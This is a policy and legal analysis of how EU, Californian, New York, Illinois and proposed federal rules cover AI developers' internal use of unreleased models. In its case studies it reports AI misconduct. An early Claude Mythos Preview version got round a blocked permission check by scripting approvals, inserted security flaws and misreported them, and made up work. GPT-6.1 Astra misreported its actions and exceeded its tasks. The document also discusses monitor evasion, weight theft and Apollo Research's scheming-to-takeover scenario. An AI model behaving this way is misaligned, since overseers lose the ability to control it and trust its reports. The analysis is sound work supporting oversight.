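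Applied to AI, this gives two tests, scale and purpose. Pistillo's examples of scientific research include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the fault, and models built to study how neural networks compute their answers. His examples of product-oriented research include methods to fix weaknesses in AI systems and to use graphics processors more efficiently. The hypothetical tool that writes training code would count as product-oriented.

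Scale is a doubtful test of whether work counts as scientific research. Pistillo acknowledges that the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and clearly scientific, and the EU's data protection regulation interprets scientific research broadly, including applied and privately funded work. Purpose is also a doubtful test, because a developer can use a discovery made out of curiosity in a later model. Pistillo gives the example of an AI system that invents a new learning method, which its developer then adopts for all its future models.

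The words "specifically" and "sole" make the exclusion narrower than these difficulties suggest, because the model must be both trained and used for a scientific purpose. A developer that trained a model to sell and then let its scientists use it would not qualify, and a research model would lose its exclusion if engineers started using it to improve products. Outsiders would have trouble detecting such a change in use.

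### Duties before and after market placement

A developer that plans to release a model may have duties before the release, whether or not internal use counts as placing the model on the market. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The European Commission accepts that this limits the general exclusion of research and development in Article 2(8), and it expects discussions with these providers to begin early in development.

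The Commission says these early duties apply to models "intended for, but prior to, the placing on the market". A developer that plans to release a model in the EU must therefore consider the model's risks while it is still in-house. If the developer plans to keep the model in-house permanently, whether the early duties apply depends on the same dispute as the other duties. Developers can also change their plans, and an intention to release is much harder to verify than a release.

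The European Commission's definition of a model closes part of this gap. Under this definition, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage in which it learns from huge amounts of data. All versions that the same company later derives from that run count as one model. If a developer releases a chatbot in the EU and then trains a stronger version from the same base for its engineers, that version is part of a model already on the market, so the duty to keep assessing risks covers it. The duty also covers a helpful-only version that customers never see.

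This interpretation covers much internal use even without Pistillo's argument. But it does not cover a model from a new pre-training run until the developer places some version of that model on the market. Such a model is often the company's most capable, so this gap matters more than its size suggests.

The same definition can also postpone duties. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission, a model released today may still qualify for this delay if it is based on an older pre-training run. An in-house version based on the same run presumably would too.

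### The Code of Practice and its Model Report

Independent experts wrote the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help developers comply with these duties, and several developers have signed it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including before they place it on the market.

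According to Pistillo, the code addresses internal use more directly than the Act does. Developers may proceed with the development, sale "and/or the use" of a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and the code's glossary defines use to include use by the signatory itself. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A signatory following these passages would assess a new model before using it internally, much as it would under the Seoul commitments if "deploying" included internal deployment.

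The code also requires a detailed Safety and Security Model Report. In it, a developer must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or test other models. The developer must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security did not plan to ask American developers for this information.

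But BCLP notes that the developer has to send this report to the AI Office only before placing the model on the market. If the Act is read so that internal use doesn't count as placing on the market, a company could use a model in Paris for six months and report on that use shortly before release. Officials would learn a lot about how the company had used the model, but too late to influence that use.

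The code's drafters had little freedom to choose an earlier trigger. Developers follow the code to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55, which impose duties on "providers", and a provider of a model is by definition someone who places it on the market. The European Commission had also ruled out using the code to define the Act's key concepts. The drafters could ask for more information about internal use, but they could not declare that it counted as placing a model on the market. The timing also has a practical advantage, since a report written just before release describes the version that customers will get.

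If Pistillo is right, letting staff in the EU use the system would place the model on the market. The report would then be due before they started using it, without any change to the code's wording.

### Enforcement

Under the timetable in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. It bases enforcement on its own interpretation of the Act, but its *General FAQ* acknowledges that this interpretation is not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A developer fined over a model it had never released could challenge the Commission's interpretation in that court.

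The European Commission would first have to know about the model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that a model will cross it. The Commission expects companies to estimate the computing power before the large pre-training run begins, so the notice can arrive months before anyone uses the model. The provider must give the amount to two significant figures and explain the estimate. It need not say who will use the model or for what, so officials would have to ask.

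A provider that fails to notify the Commission can be fined. But a company that keeps a model in-house may believe it is not the model's provider and does not have to give notice. The Commission is therefore least likely to hear about the models whose status is most in doubt. It could learn of one from a leak, an incident or the company's publications, but by then staff might have been using the model for months.

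## Duties for release and for internal use in American law

American state lawmakers avoided the European argument over what counts as a market by writing their own rules for when a developer's duties apply. In August 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a developer to assess a new model before using it internally, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. California and New York have since adopted laws that also address internal use. These laws mostly require companies to describe and report how they manage the risks, and neither forbids a company from using a model that is too dangerous.

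### SB 1047 did not wait for release

The California Legislature's SB 1047 (2024), formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Executive Order 14110 required reports at the same computing threshold, but the California bill required much more.

Some duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also had to explain how the tests addressed the risk of the model helping to create another powerful model in a dangerous way. This risk resembles a central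 worry about internal use, that an AI system will help build its successor.

A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model". Use to comply with the law was also exempt. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for any non-exempt purpose.

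If engineers wanted to use a new, unreleased model to write training code for the next one, the company would have had to assess the new model first, because the training exemption most naturally covers only training of the model in question. The exemption would have applied if they only used the model to generate data for its own further training. A company might have tried to describe its engineers' early work with a model as evaluation, but the word "exclusively" makes that difficult, because a trial that also produces code the company keeps has two purposes.

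Parts of the bill still assumed that a model would be released. Developers had to keep their test records for as long as a model was available for "commercial, public, or foreseeably public use", plus five years, and it is unclear how long that would be for a model that was never released. But the first compliance statement was due to California's attorney general within 30 days of a model's first use beyond training and testing, even if only the company's own staff used it.

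A digest on Plural Policy's website, apparently of an earlier version of the bill, describes a narrower ban, on using a dangerous model "commercially or publicly". If the digest is of an earlier version, legislators widened the ban before passing the bill.

Later descriptions of SB 1047 did not always reflect that its duties could apply before release. In a 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the bill would have required risk assessments and safeguards "before releasing the models". The next sentence mentions a ban on "releasing or using" dangerous models, so the committee had not overlooked use altogether. Still, a reader would think that the assessment could wait until release. The White House had similarly presented its reporting rule as a check before models became public.

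### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. Giving it to an outside organisation mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer does not have to publish this report for a model it keeps in-house.

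The law's definition of catastrophic risk is broader, covering a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things, all of which could happen before release: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful supervision, or a model that evades control.

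Large developers therefore have separate duties for internal use. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must then follow that framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

However, the framework can be quite weak. Delaney and colleagues point out that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the plan a company has to write and follow. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill similarly in September 2025, as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. SB 1047 would have let officials challenge a company's safeguards as unreasonable. Under SB 53, they can challenge a company for breaking its own rules or making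 misleading statements about them, but not simply for having poor rules.

### The quarterly summaries

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

This duty can inform officials early enough to be useful. For example, Anthropic staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. A company filing at the end of March could have told officials about such a model a week before the announcement and five weeks after staff first had access.

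Whether the March summary would have mentioned the model depends on whether the company had assessed it by then. The phrase "any assessment" suggests that a company has to summarise the assessments it makes, while its own framework determines when it makes them. Kwon and Casper note that a company might assess a system in January, then retrain it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March the system could be much more capable, even though the company had judged each change too small to require a new assessment.

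SB 53 also leaves the content of the summaries largely to the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a useful summary might cover which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to fool the monitoring. Officials could learn much from this without seeing the company's code. Charnock and colleagues also propose that developers keep the information current by reporting certain test scores with every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

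The public cannot obtain the summaries through California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office must publish a yearly report, but only on safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. Legislators reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety. That is a good reason to withhold an account of how a company guards against its own employees, which Delaney and colleagues would also keep confidential. But they think reports on misbehaving AI are more suitable for public summary, and SB 53 does not require companies to publish such a summary about internal use.

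### Incidents inside the company

Developers must report critical safety incidents whether or not they have released the model, and the reporting form must record whether internal use was involved. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, even if this causes no injury or damage, provided that the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

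The definition is much narrower for stolen weights, which count only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. If an in-house model copied its weights to an outside server without deceiving anyone, and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report it. The European Commission treats such copying as a serious incident in itself, and SB 1047 would have covered an "escape of the model weights" that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

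Employees could also provide information. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a substantial danger to the authorities. An engineer who merely uses the model every day may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still applies.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the law close to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version left out third-party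 audits and whistleblower protections.

California and New York now use the same definition of "deploy", the same trigger for public transparency reports, and nearly the same duties for internal use. The amended text from the New York State Senate differs from California's in several details.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
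| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule set by the developer | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the regulator accepts |
| Sharing the summaries with other agencies | No express provision | Allowed at the regulator's discretion |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Required to develop, deploy or operate a model in the state |
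| Maximum fine, in actions by the attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's registration duty applies to a company that develops or operates a model in the state, whether or not the company releases the model. The company must identify its owners, offices and contacts, but does not have to list its models.

The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". If a company builds a model in California and only its staff in California use it, New York's duties probably do not apply. They probably would apply if engineers in a New York office also used it, since the model would be operating partly in the state. As with the EU's AI Act, a company might avoid some duties by withholding a new model from one office, though SB 53 would still apply in California.

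### What counts as extensive use

Both states require a large developer's framework to cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither state defines "extensively", which Kwon and Casper note could refer to how long staff use the model, how much they use it, how closely it is integrated with other systems, or how heavily the company relies on its output.

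Mythos Preview is a fairly clear example of extensive use. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

Suppose five evaluators run a new model in a sandbox for a week to see whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody else has access. A review before extensive use should not yet be necessary, even if the work is important, because few people are involved, the period is short, and the company relies on the output only to judge the model. Requiring a review at this point would also be awkward, because the evaluators are still producing the evidence for it.

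The law is harder to apply when a team of three engineers lets an unreleased model change the training code for its successor. The team uses the model only a little, but a hidden flaw could affect every later model. The law's purpose favours a review, but "extensively" ordinarily refers to quantity, so a company could reasonably conclude that it did not need one. Google's change from "large scale" to "high-risk" internal deployment avoids this problem.

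Kwon and Casper seem to overstate the role of extensive use when they treat it as the threshold that triggers regulatory duties for internal systems. The word "extensive" appears only in the requirement about reviews. The duties to manage internal risk and send summaries apply to any internal use, so a company could not escape them by keeping the number of users small. But the review is the only one of these duties that the laws link to a decision to begin using a model, so a company that avoids it may avoid the main check before use starts.

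Companies can largely decide for themselves what counts as extensive use by defining it in their frameworks. If a company writes that it will review a model before more than 50 employees use it, for example, it has to do so or risk a fine. New York's regulator could also adopt a common definition, because it has general power to make rules under the RAISE Act. California's Department of Technology recommends yearly updates to the definitions of covered models and developers, but it is not tasked with defining extensive use.

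Even a precise definition might not produce a timely review if nobody clearly decides to begin using the model internally. Kwon and Casper observe that a model can pass gradually from experiments into work the company depends on. A limit on users or permissions would help, because the company can record when it is crossed.

### The federal proposal

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, members of Congress introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems. The evaluations would look for dangers such as scheming and loss of control, which could arise while a system is still in-house.

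As Kwon and Casper describe it, the bill would require developers to take part in the programme and supply code, training data and weights on request. It would also prohibit them from deploying a system without complying. Deploying a system means releasing it or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer", so the prohibition would not cover internal use.

The duty to take part could reach further, since it covers developers of advanced systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". An AI company that automates its own research arguably fits. The department could then demand far more detailed evidence about an in-house model than California receives in a summary. But it would first have to know the model existed, and Kwon and Casper think a company could run a powerful internal system for years without officials finding out. SB 1047 would have banned dangerous internal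 use directly, and its 30-day statement would have given officials a date by which to expect notice.

A federal law could also override parts of the state laws. By its terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress preempted the state duties and replaced them with only a ban on unsafe release, companies would have fewer duties for internal use than they have now.

### Audits in Illinois

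Illinois adopted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties delayed until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It follows the approach of the Californian and New York laws. In the Senate-passed version published by the Illinois General Assembly, "deploy" again means making a model available to a third party. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes the same split in the bill that both chambers approved, which requires transparency reports before deployment and a framework that addresses risks from internal use.

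Illinois also requires annual audits by independent third parties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that neither California nor New York has such a requirement, and that the audits examine whether large developers comply. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither date depends on the release of a model.

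The audits should cover internal use, because a developer must have a framework that addresses it in order to comply. An auditor could check whether the company reviewed a model when its framework required a review, or whether the monitoring it described was running. This would address a weakness in California's system, where officials have only the company's own summary and no independent check on it.

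A company could pass a compliance audit and still take considerable risks if its framework sets few limits on what its engineers may do with an unreleased model. An annual audit may also come too late to change anything. If staff use a model for two months and the company then retires it, the auditor may have only the logs to examine, if the framework required the company to keep them.

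## How release deadlines draw testing and scrutiny away from internal use

Companies have a limited number of evaluators, and journalists, researchers and officials have limited time, so people tend to examine a model around its launch, even though release rules allow developers to test it and tell the public about it earlier. Internal use can therefore escape attention. Developers schedule tests and the publication of safety documents for launch, when their staff are already using the model. Outsiders can investigate only the models they can reach, and regulators can ask only about models they know exist. Withholding a model can also look like a complete safety measure, even though the company still has it.

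### METR's objection to relying on tests before release

The evaluation non-profit METR argued in January 2025 that AI developers' safety policies and the work of outside evaluators, including its own, had centered on testing before release, as is normal for other products. Carmakers crash-test their cars, toy companies check for choking hazards, and makers of medical devices run clinical trials. These products mainly endanger the people who use them, so it makes sense to finish testing before sale. The same approach would be a good one for AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or very wide use.

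A company can endanger the public merely by having a powerful model or using it in-house. METR pointed to theft of the model's weights, misuse by employees, and AI agents that pursue goals nobody intended, perhaps by persuading or coercing people into helping them. A test shortly before launch does little to prevent theft, and it comes too late to prevent harm that employees or agents have already caused.

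The risk of theft is also hard for a company to remove. Withdrawing a model from sale protects the public from malicious customers, and stopping internal use ends the risks of that use. But thieves can steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them, even if nobody is running the model.

METR also objected to secrecy. If a company announces a model only when it releases it, the public has already borne some risk without knowing or agreeing to it, and has less time to prepare. For example, an image generator without safeguards can produce extremely realistic pictures of any scene, and people are easier to fool if they do not know to be suspicious of such pictures.

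METR wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wanted them to secure the model's weights before building anything more powerful, monitor what employees and AI agents do, publish their rules for unreleased models, and protect whistleblowers. METR did not ask companies to publish everything, because it accepted that openness can conflict with security and that keeping a model secret gives some protection against thieves.

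METR still wanted developers to test models before release. It agreed that these tests can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks or large numbers of people learning how to make weapons of mass destruction, and considered them probably necessary but not sufficient. It emphasised the earlier stages because it thought developers neglected them much more. Its argument at the time was based on the nature of the risks, and it gave no example of internal use that had hurt the public.

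### Three assumptions from product regulation

Kwon and Casper make a similar argument about legislation. They think that AI laws inherited three assumptions from product regulation, and that none of them holds for internal use.

Development can continue after deployment begins. When engineers use a model to write training code, it does useful work for the company while helping to develop the next model.

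The second assumption is that risks come mainly from external use, though some of the most serious may arise in-house, before release. The third is that duties should begin when a product enters the market, so a model that a company never sells may never be subject to them.

Kwon and Casper add that internal use comes "upstream" of release. A company's use of its best models in research affects which products it can sell later, and how soon. So even someone who cares only about the safety of released products has reason to care about internal use.

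Kwon and Casper infer these assumptions from how the laws work, which is weaker evidence of what lawmakers were thinking. Their account fits the EU best because the phrase "placing on the market" comes directly from product law. It fits California and New York less well because both states tied public reports to release but wrote separate duties for internal use. They also leave open whether the focus on release reflects sensible priorities, and want lawmakers to decide that deliberately instead of adopting the answer from rules for other products.

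### What Anthropic checked before staff used Mythos Preview

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which spent six weeks in-house, describes how Anthropic handled internal use of earlier models. Staff could use a new version as soon as it seemed ready, based on capability and safety tests that Anthropic ran during training. Early versions could then take many actions in coding tools without asking a person for approval. Anthropic did not separately review whether the model was safe to use inside the company.

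Mythos Preview seemed so capable during training that Anthropic added a 24-hour review, during which only a small group could use the model and the company kept it out of its ordinary coding tools. Specialists in alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intends), security and the internal workings of models ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. They replayed a week of employees' real requests to coding agents, checked whether the model was underperforming on purpose, and tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

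The model refused to steal anything. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Staff got access on 24 February 2026. But the tests also showed that the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes made up steps in its work or submitted proofs it knew were wrong.

The review missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. It admitted it had not known how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them.

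Findings from the company's monitoring system give an idea of what could go wrong. One early version of the model tried to start a second AI agent that could skip permission checks, and Anthropic's software blocked the attempt. The model then started an agent with normal permissions and wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever the agent asked for permission. When staff asked them to look for security flaws, early versions occasionally inserted flaws into the software and reported them as existing ones, though only in a sandbox. Such behaviour was rare, with attempts to get around restrictions occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses and clear dishonesty in fewer than one in 500,000.

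Anthropic gave several reasons why the review had missed so much. The worst behaviour was rare and tended to appear in long sessions on networked computers, which were hard to reproduce in automated tests. Only a small group had access, which limited the variety of tasks. The testers also had only 24 hours, so they concentrated on the most blatant failures.

By comparison, the full alignment assessment in the system card took experts many hundreds of hours. People read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, and software generated at least tens of thousands more. This work continued throughout the later stages of training and drew on what staff had seen, so Anthropic did not do all of it just before launch. Still, Anthropic did much less testing before deciding to let staff use the model than before deciding to let partners have it.

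A longer review might not have helped much, because Anthropic found the worst problems by watching employees use the model for real work. It changed the model's training several times in response, and the version that partners received behaved much better. This could justify the usual order, since internal use is itself a form of testing that protects customers. But it puts the company's own systems at risk, which makes controls on staff use more important. The case supports METR's call for monitoring more strongly than its call for earlier tests, although Anthropic thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models.

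The case is also limited as evidence for the first pathway. It is one company's account of its own conduct, and it concerns a model that got more checks before internal use than earlier ones had. It shows that most testing came after staff had begun using the model. Showing that the launch drew effort away from earlier tests would also require knowing what the evaluators would have done without a launch to prepare for.

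### Safety documents that appear on launch day

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, is dated 7 April, the day the company announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's scaling policy helps explain the timing. Anthropic says it publishes a system card with each major release. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, it must also publicly discuss how the new model changes the analysis.

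Claude Opus 4.6 was the most capable model in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. The company's staff began using a much stronger model that same month, but Anthropic was not required to update its published analysis until the release in April.

OpenAI likewise published its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day it released the model. But it had already told the public about the main danger. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. A developer can therefore warn people about a model before its full assessment is ready to publish.

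Unreleased models can still appear in the public record. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes two internal models, according to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). One is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and the company intends it only for internal use. Anthropic's regular risk reports gave it an occasion to describe the model, even though the model may never launch.

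Nobody outside the companies knows how many models have gone undocumented, and the number may grow. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may become reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, since selling them would help competitors. If so, documents tied to release would leave out some of the models with the largest effect on AI research.

### What outsiders could learn, and when

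The public first heard about Mythos Preview by accident. On 26 March, 30 days after Anthropic's staff got access, a Fortune reporter revealed that the company had left a draft blog post about the model in a publicly searchable data store (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). The store held close to 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers.

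| Date in 2026 | Inside Anthropic | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 February | A small group reviews an early version for 24 hours | No announcement |
| 24 February | Staff begin using an early version | No announcement |
| 26 March | Internal use continues while some customers test the model | The model exists, and Anthropic thinks it poses serious cybersecurity risks |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and its release to selected partners | When internal use began, what the review checked, and what it missed |

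The public learned of the model from the leak 12 days before the announcement. Nolan's article described the model's abilities and planned release but did not report that Anthropic's staff had been using it for a month. The leaked draft was written to publicize the launch. If Anthropic had planned to keep the model in-house, it would have had no reason to write the draft, and Nolan might have found nothing.

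Outside partners could not have filled the gap either. Anthropic says that their small-scale use produced no reports of serious alignment incidents, while internal use produced a few dozen. Partners used the model less, and nearly all the incidents involved early versions, so the difference doesn't show that the model was safer with them. But a journalist who interviewed every partner would probably have learned nothing about the incidents inside Anthropic.

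Publishing the information did not guarantee that people would notice it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes the 24-hour review as an "important, overlooked detail". That is one organisation's impression, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the coverage dealt with internal use. Still, one would expect people to overlook the review if most of them read a system card to find out about a product.

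Outsiders can also learn about an in-house model when it harms them. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI has since deactivated the model. The company has not publicly named it, and outsiders might never have heard of it without the attack.

### What regulators need to know before they can ask

A regulator normally decides whether an activity falls under its authority, then demands information, assesses whether the company has complied, and enforces the rules. Kwon and Casper argue that this order does not work for in-house models. To decide whether a model falls under their authority, officials need facts such as how much computing power the company used to train it and what it can do, but they often cannot demand those facts until they have made that decision.

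Even with strong powers, such as those under the proposed federal evaluation programme or New York's register of large developers, officials would still have to find out which in-house models exist.

Some officials did learn about Mythos Preview through testing. Anthropic gave the model to several outside groups, including government organisations, and used their results in its risk assessment. But SB 53, which was already in force, required only summaries of the company's risk assessments and gave California no power to insist on testing the model itself.

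Of the five pathways, this one depends least on release. Biden's executive order required companies to report their training plans, and the EU requires notice when a model crosses a computing threshold. Both rules could alert officials to a model before anyone had used it. Regulators would remain unaware of a model only if companies didn't have to report anything before its release, or if regulators never followed up on an earlier notice. The evidence for this pathway is also mostly legal reasoning, because a real case of an undetected model would be hard to find.

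### When withholding a model looks like enough

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes inaccurately described what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions.

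It is unclear how final the decision was. Rai describes the release as shelved, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had scrapped it. Shelving or cancelling a release does not by itself stop a company from training the model further or using it for research. Neither Rai nor Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports whether OpenAI's staff could still use the model.

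Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe in-house as well. "But when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar," Jain added, according to Israel National News, which cited CNBC.

There are good reasons to set a higher bar for release than for internal use. A company has far more customers than employees and knows much less about the customers. It can watch its own staff closely and switch the model off quickly if something goes wrong. Withholding a model also prevents nearly all misuse by strangers.

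But the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were different. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions could do at least as much damage to a company that lets it edit training code as to a customer who asks it to build a website. Withholding the model from release protects the customer, but the company's own research remains at risk unless staff stop using the model or other controls work.

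OpenAI took precautions beyond withholding models from release. In August it had paused internal work on the earlier GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office quotes OpenAI as saying that it monitored that model for risky actions in all agentic uses, "including training and evaluation". According to Israel National News, there were also reports that OpenAI had temporarily stopped training some of its most advanced models in the same week that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The case is therefore evidence that OpenAI applied a lower standard to internal use than to release, but not that it had no standard for internal use.

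Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, an ability that would have been useful to criminals. The restriction did nothing about the model's behaviour inside Anthropic, which the company had to address with monitoring and further training. Someone who heard only that Anthropic had held back a dangerous model might reasonably have thought the danger was over.

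AI developers' first scaling policies already required them to protect the weights of dangerous unreleased models, so METR's 2025 phrase "treating undeployed AI systems as completely safe" goes too far as a description of developers. It may better describe how the public understands release decisions, but there is little direct evidence of that.

### Pathogens, chemicals and reactors

METR points out that researchers studying dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before deployment. It wants similar requirements for AI systems that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons.

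A pathogen laboratory illustrates METR's argument about risks to third parties. If the laboratory had no product or customers, a rule that applied only after a sale would never cover it, but a virus that escaped could still infect people who had never heard of the laboratory.

Nuclear power is a closer analogy to internal use. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear facilities have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. A power company sells electricity but keeps the reactor, much as an AI developer might sell products built with a model it keeps in-house. The inspectors watch the reactor because it could harm people while it is running, and they can't assess that danger from the quality of the electricity.

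Kwon and Casper also mention drug companies, which must send regulators detailed trial plans and results before and during testing. This comparison is less exact, because a trial already exposes people outside the company to the drug. METR even used clinical trials of medical devices as an example of ordinary product testing. Still, the drug rules show that a regulator can oversee a product before it is finished and sold.

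REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, uses a different kind of trigger. Its one-tonne limit on scientific research depends on how much of a substance people use, and it applies whether or not anyone has sold any.

Kwon and Casper suggest that an AI law could set a similar limit on the total computing power a company spends on running a model. This would be relatively easy to check, but it might not track the risk well. A model needs little computing power to insert a flaw into training code, while staff could use far more on harmless meeting summaries. Duties could instead depend on what the model does, for example whether it can access sensitive infrastructure or does work the company relies on. This would fit the risk better, but officials would have to trust the company's description of how it uses the model.

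All these comparisons share a weakness. Scientists usually know that a virus is dangerous before they order a sample, and a reactor's operator knows that it contains nuclear fuel, but an AI developer has to test a new model to find out whether it is dangerous. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview shows how much the first tests can miss. A law that imposed strict duties only on dangerous models would therefore also need a simpler trigger, such as computing power or the start of internal use, to make companies test for danger.

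## How internal use came to policymakers' attention, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 METR sent the Bureau of Industry and Security suggestions on red-teaming and security for its proposed reporting rule, which would have covered unreleased models. In January 2025 METR argued publicly that a model could be dangerous before release. Outsiders had little evidence to check this against, and the International AI Safety Report of 2025 noted that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". Until July 2026, people worried about internal use mostly had to reason about what might go wrong. That month, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which models had broken out of its test environments.

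### Apollo Research's two scenarios

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for strategic deception, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* on 17 April 2025 and called it the first report of its kind. Stix and colleagues argued that because AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable staff, the company gains a great deal if models can do their work. It may then prefer to keep those models for itself, so the strongest systems might only ever be used inside the company.

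One of their scenarios is loss of control. A company uses a model for AI research, the research produces a better model, and that model takes over the research. People find each round harder to follow. If one of these models is scheming, it could use its access to make hidden copies of itself, alter its successors' training, and gather resources until nobody could stop it.

The other scenario could happen even if the models behave as intended. A company whose research sped up in this way could gain enormous economic and political power before anyone outside noticed. Stix and colleagues thought a small group, or even one person, might use the company's models to carry out a coup.

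Both scenarios depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research and on outsiders failing to see it. Stix and colleagues based the speedup partly on the views of AI companies' chief executives, who expected human-level AI within about five years. This is weak evidence, because chief executives have an incentive to impress investors. Stix and colleagues also chose not to cover most forms of misuse and other kinds of misalignment.

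They made five recommendations, all addressed to companies:

1. Extend scaling policies to internal use, and test models for scheming before staff start using them.
2. Decide who may use the most advanced in-house systems and for what, with tiers of access and possibly security clearances.
3. Set up a technical team to supervise internal deployment and a separate board to oversee decisions about it.
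4. Share information about in-house systems, their test results and their safeguards with cleared staff and government agencies.
5. Agree emergency plans with governments, for use after a serious incident or a whistleblower's report.

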